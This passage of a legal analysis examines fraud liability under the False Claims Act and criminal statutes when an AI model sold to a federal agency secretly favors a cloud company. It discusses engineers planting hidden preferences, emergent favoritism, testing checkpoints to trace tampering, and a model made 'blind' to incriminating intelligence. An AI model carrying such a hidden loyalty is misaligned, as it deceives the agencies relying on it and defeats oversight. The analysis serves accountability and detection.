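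Under either approach, it would be hard to hold the developer liable here, because the engineer meant to benefit somebody else and probably never dealt with the agency. If the engineer had made the model favor the developer's own cloud service to increase its sales, the government would have a much better argument that the engineer acted for the developer. The developer might then be liable even though its executives knew nothing about the tampering.

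Another difficulty is that the engineer may not have known about the signed statement. Under the rule that Judge Hogan followed in the Dell case, the government can't combine the engineer's knowledge with the signer's. But in *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.* (2003), the Fourth Circuit declined to require that one employee know about both the misconduct and the certification. It worried that companies would otherwise set up separate certifying offices and keep them ignorant. This reasoning seems sound for an AI developer, where the people who train models rarely sign federal forms, but it would not by itself solve the problem of an engineer acting against the company.

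The engineer can be personally liable for causing the false claims. Courts commonly ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in producing the claim and whether the claim was foreseeable. An engineer who tampered with the agency's version would have trouble denying either. One who altered a general model with no idea that the government would buy it could reasonably deny knowing of any claim. An engineer who later learned of the sale but kept quiet falls between these two cases.

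The government does pursue individuals. Gibson Dunn reports that it won a judgment of about $31 million in March 2026 against a salesman who allegedly referred patients to a pharmacy for kickbacks. He did not respond to the government's motion. In another case, the head of an insurer's medical analytics arm agreed to pay $2 million to settle, according to KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay*. A typical engineer could not pay anything close to the losses on a $60 million contract, so the government would still want a way to hold the company liable.

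It might get one if the company finds the tampering. Suppose security staff report it to senior managers after the 14th invoice, and the managers say nothing because they don't want to lose the contract. The company then submits the last ten invoices, worth $25 million, knowing its statement was false. It could also owe money for knowingly keeping earlier overpayments.

### When the behavior may have emerged in training

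A developer could also say that nobody gave the model this preference. Fina and Suzor expect suppliers to blame emergent behavior or "algorithmic drift," meaning changes nobody intended. This is a serious defense, because models do pick up preferences by accident. If a cloud company has published thousands of helpful tutorials, a model trained on them might recommend that company too often. The government has to prove knowledge, so it would lose if the innocent explanation were equally likely.

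The defense's drift argument is weaker for most language models. Their weights usually stay fixed between releases, so a preference that appears overnight suggests someone replaced the model, changed its instructions or gave it different information to draw on. The developer should have records of those changes.

Investigators could test the rest of the defense by comparing saved versions of the model from different stages of training. If the favoritism appeared just after one engineer added a dataset, they could train a copy without that dataset to see whether it disappeared. The result would help establish the cause but wouldn't prove intent, since the engineer might have added bad data carelessly. The government would still want messages or a witness. It would also need the old versions, and Fina and Suzor warn that the model at issue may no longer exist in its original form by the time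 of a lawsuit. An agency could require the supplier to preserve each version it delivers, along with the training records.

The defense is also much weaker once the company's leaders learn of the behavior. Suppose the developer's own tests expose accidental favoritism in the tenth month, and the chief executive tells staff to leave it alone because the cloud company is a major investor. Nobody planted the preference, so it may not count as a hidden behavior. But the chief executive has stopped reasonable efforts at objectivity, and the developer can't honestly keep billing as if nothing had changed.

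National Law Review warns that contractors could face liability if contamination of their training data was "knowable and undisclosed." This goes too far if it means any discoverable problem is enough for liability, because the Act doesn't punish negligence.

### The developer knew but the reseller did not

Suppose the agency bought the same model through a reseller, which signed the statement after the developer assured it that the model had no hidden preferences. The developer's executives knew the assurance was false.

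The reseller's 24 invoices are claims, and the developer's own bills to the reseller can be claims too. The false statement makes the reseller's invoices false, but the reseller did not know the statement was false and should not be liable. The developer is the likely defendant because it caused the false claims by lying to a company that it knew would repeat the lie to an agency. The false statement is as material as it was in a direct sale, because the agency asked the same question and relied on the answer.

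This version is much harder for the government if the agency never asked for a statement. If the reseller runs the model on its own computers, GSA's clause may not bind the developer. In that case, the developer may not have made a promise to anyone that covers the loyalty. The government would have to find a misleading model card, sales document or license term and show that it influenced the purchase.

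The number of penalties could also change. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a supplier sent falsely marked electron tubes to a contractor in three shipments, and the contractor sent the government 35 invoices. The Supreme Court allowed three penalties against the supplier because it counted the supplier's own acts. A developer that gave a reseller a single false assurance could argue that it owes one penalty instead of 24, though this would save it little on a contract this large.

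If the reseller learns the truth halfway through and keeps selling the model, it becomes a defendant too. The same may be true if it ignores a specific warning from one of the developer's engineers.

### An official asked for the loyalty

In the last version, a senior official at the agency has a financial interest in the cloud company and privately asks the developer to make the model favor it. The developer agrees and signs the same false statement. The invoices are still claims, but the developer can now argue that the government knew what it was buying.

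If the official had openly changed the contract through the contracting officer, the argument would probably succeed. The model would do what the contract required, and the agency could hardly call the preference hidden. The purchase might be corrupt or break other rules, but it would not defraud an agency that had knowingly agreed to the preference.

If an official privately requested the tampering, the government's knowledge can weaken a fraud case in two ways. If the government paid despite actual knowledge of the problem, that is strong evidence that the problem was not material. A developer that honestly followed an authorized official's instructions also may not have knowingly submitted a false claim. But in *Hagood v. Sonoma County Water Agency* (1991), the Ninth Circuit wrote that officials' knowledge of a falsehood "is not in itself a defense." A court would have to ask who knew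 and what authority that person had.

The Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that people who deal with the government take the risk that an official lacks authority. A political appointee usually can't change a contract by privately asking the supplier to do something different. A corrupt official is also acting against the agency, so it would be odd to treat the official's knowledge as the agency's. Much the same reasoning may protect a company from having a rogue engineer's knowledge attributed to it.

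The developer could still have a good defense under *SuperValu* if it sincerely, and not recklessly, believed that the official had authority. An instruction never to tell the contracting officer would make that belief hard to credit. A developer that receives such a request could protect itself by asking the contracting officer to confirm it in writing.

The likely defendants are the developer and perhaps the official, who helped cause the false claims and may have joined a conspiracy. But the Act bars whistleblowers from suing a senior executive branch official, though not a developer, based on information the government already had. The official might argue that their own knowledge counts as the government's, though a court could reject that argument as self-serving.

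The larger obstacle is that the official's allies may persuade the Justice Department to have the suit dismissed. Dillingham and colleagues describe an even more dangerous loyalty that would make a model "blind" to intelligence incriminating the person it favored. An official with such a model would have a strong reason to prevent any investigation.

### What the violator would owe

Assume that the model would have been worth the full $60 million without the tampering, and that all 24 invoices were false. At the current penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 per claim, the exposure is:

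| | Model was worthless | Model lost 10% of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $60 million | $6 million |
| Loss after tripling | $180 million | $18 million |
| Penalties for 24 claims | $343,392 to $686,856 | $343,392 to $686,856 |
| Total | $180,343,392 to $180,686,856 | $18,343,392 to $18,686,856 |

The total excludes the costs of the suit. The two columns differ by about $162 million, so most of the dispute at trial could be about value.

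A court might well prefer a figure closer to 10% if the model still wrote good summaries on every subject except cloud computing. In eviCore, Judge Marrero held that a worthless service must be equivalent to no performance at all. He was testing falsity rather than damages, but his standard suggests that a judge might doubt the claim that a mostly useful AI system was worth nothing. The government would therefore do better to base its case on the false statement than on a claim that the model was useless.

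Tripling and penalties can also increase smaller jury awards. According to Bloomberg Law's *Athena Construction Ordered to Pay $1 Million in Fraud Suit* (2026), a Washington jury found in May 2026 that Athena Construction had submitted 18 false claims and awarded about $1 million, which the whistleblower's lawyer expected to grow to nearly $4.5 million.

These sums could ruin a small reseller, but a leading AI developer could absorb them. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The larger total is slightly less than one day's revenue, and the smaller is about two and a half hours' revenue. Revenue isn't profit, and the company had an operating loss that quarter. Even so, the threat of damages alone might not deter a developer of that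 size from tampering if its leaders valued influence over an agency.

### Licenses for a dollar and free access

Many agencies have paid far less than $60 million. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1 per agency under OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating government-wide prices. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI later charged 42 cents for Grok.

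If an agency paid $1 for a model on one invoice, the tripled damages would be $3 if the model was worthless and 30 cents if it lost 10% of its value. In either case, the developer would also owe one penalty, for a total of roughly $14,308 to $28,622. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in 7 to 13 seconds. If 43 agencies each bought a license under a separate invoice, the penalties would total $615,244 to $1,230,617.

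The government could seek higher damages by arguing that they should be based on market value rather than price. In *Bornstein*, the Supreme Court compared the market value of what the government received with the market value of what the contract had promised. If a clean model was worth $10 million and the tampered one was worth nothing, the government might claim a $10 million loss even though it paid only a dollar. The developer would reply that the agency couldn't lose money it never spent. The Court's wording gives the government's argument some support, but a judge may hesitate to triple a loss that is almost entirely the developer's discount.

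If the agency relied on the original false statement when it bought a full-price renewal after the cheap license ended, the developer may have obtained the renewal by fraud too. The government could then recover much more for the renewal than for the original license.

If the agency got the model for free, there may be no claim. If the developer asked for the right to train on the agency's data in return, the government could make the novel argument that this was a request for property. When an agency downloads a free model but pays another company to run it, that company's invoices might be false claims if it repeated the developer's lies about the model. But the government would have to show that the developer knew somebody would bill an agency for it.

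### Criminal procurement fraud

Prosecutors have three main statutes for false bills and dishonestly obtained contracts. All are in title 18 of the U.S. Code.

| | False Claims Act | Criminal false claims (section 287) | Major Fraud Act (section 1031) | Wire fraud (section 1343) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
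| State of mind | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Knowledge that the claim is false | Knowing fraud, with intent to defraud the government or get money by false pretenses | Intent to defraud |
| Possible defendants | Anyone who presents a false claim, causes one or conspires to | Anyone who presents a false claim or willfully causes one | Anyone who commits the fraud in a federal contract or subcontract worth at least $1 million | Anyone who uses interstate communications in a scheme to get money or property |
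| Longest prison term | None | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Main financial penalty | Triple damages plus a penalty per claim | Usually up to $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for a company | Up to $1 million, or $5 million if the loss or gain is at least $500,000 | Usually up to $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for a company |

The fines apply to each offense, and a court can often impose a fine of up to twice the gain or loss instead. A conviction also makes the civil case easier to prove, because a defendant convicted of fraud can't deny the essential facts of the crime in a later False Claims Act suit over the same transaction.

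*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) made the wire fraud statute more useful against a supplier whose product mostly works. Stamatios Kousisis and a painting company won work for Pennsylvania's transportation department by promising to buy paint supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed invoices along. They argued that the state got the painting it paid for. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that someone who obtains money through a material lie can commit fraud without intending to cause a financial loss.

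An executive who lies to win the $60 million contract therefore can't defeat a wire fraud charge by proving that the model was worth the price. That proof would help a great deal in the civil case, where the damages might be zero, leaving only the penalties. Prison is then the stronger threat, especially to an executive whose company could easily pay the civil judgment.

But *Kousisis* still requires a scheme to obtain money or property. An executive who charged a dollar could argue that the money was incidental to a plan for political influence, like the officials who closed the bridge lanes in *Kelly*. If the model was free, prosecutors could argue that the agency lost its right to make an informed choice, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), holding that information a person needs to make economic decisions is not property under the wire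 fraud statute. The Major Fraud Act would not apply to a one-dollar contract. Section 287, however, has no minimum amount, so in principle a knowingly false bill for a dollar is a felony.

### Conduct that each kind of law covers

Only civil law covers recklessness. If the reseller ignores a credible warning and keeps billing for the model, it may owe triple damages without having committed a crime. Criminal courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as knowing it, but carelessness about a serious risk isn't enough. A company may also be liable in civil but not criminal law for an employee who acted with apparent authority for private ends, because corporate criminal liability normally requires that the employee intended at least partly to benefit the company. In practice, the lower civil burden of proof might matter more than either difference. Jurors who think it 70%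 likely that an executive ordered the tampering should find the executive liable in the civil case and acquit in the criminal one.

Both kinds of law cover an executive who knowingly lies to win a large contract and then bills for the model. They also cover an engineer who tampers with a government edition, knows about the false assurance and understands that an agency will pay because of it. A corrupt official who arranges the scheme could also face both, along with bribery charges if the official took anything of value in return.

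Lying to a federal agency about a free model can be a crime even though there is no claim for payment. Section 1001 of title 18 forbids knowingly and willfully making a material false statement to a federal agency. An agency that receives a free model therefore has a good reason to ask for the same signed statement that an agency paying $60 million would request. If two or more people use deceit to obstruct an agency's lawful work, prosecutors might also charge them with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which doesn't have to involve money.

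The False Claims Act and the criminal fraud statutes don't cover a developer that was merely negligent, or tampering by itself. If one engineer secretly changes a free model and nobody makes a false statement to the agency about it, there is no false claim, no scheme to obtain money and no conspiracy, even if the agency uses that model to choose its suppliers.
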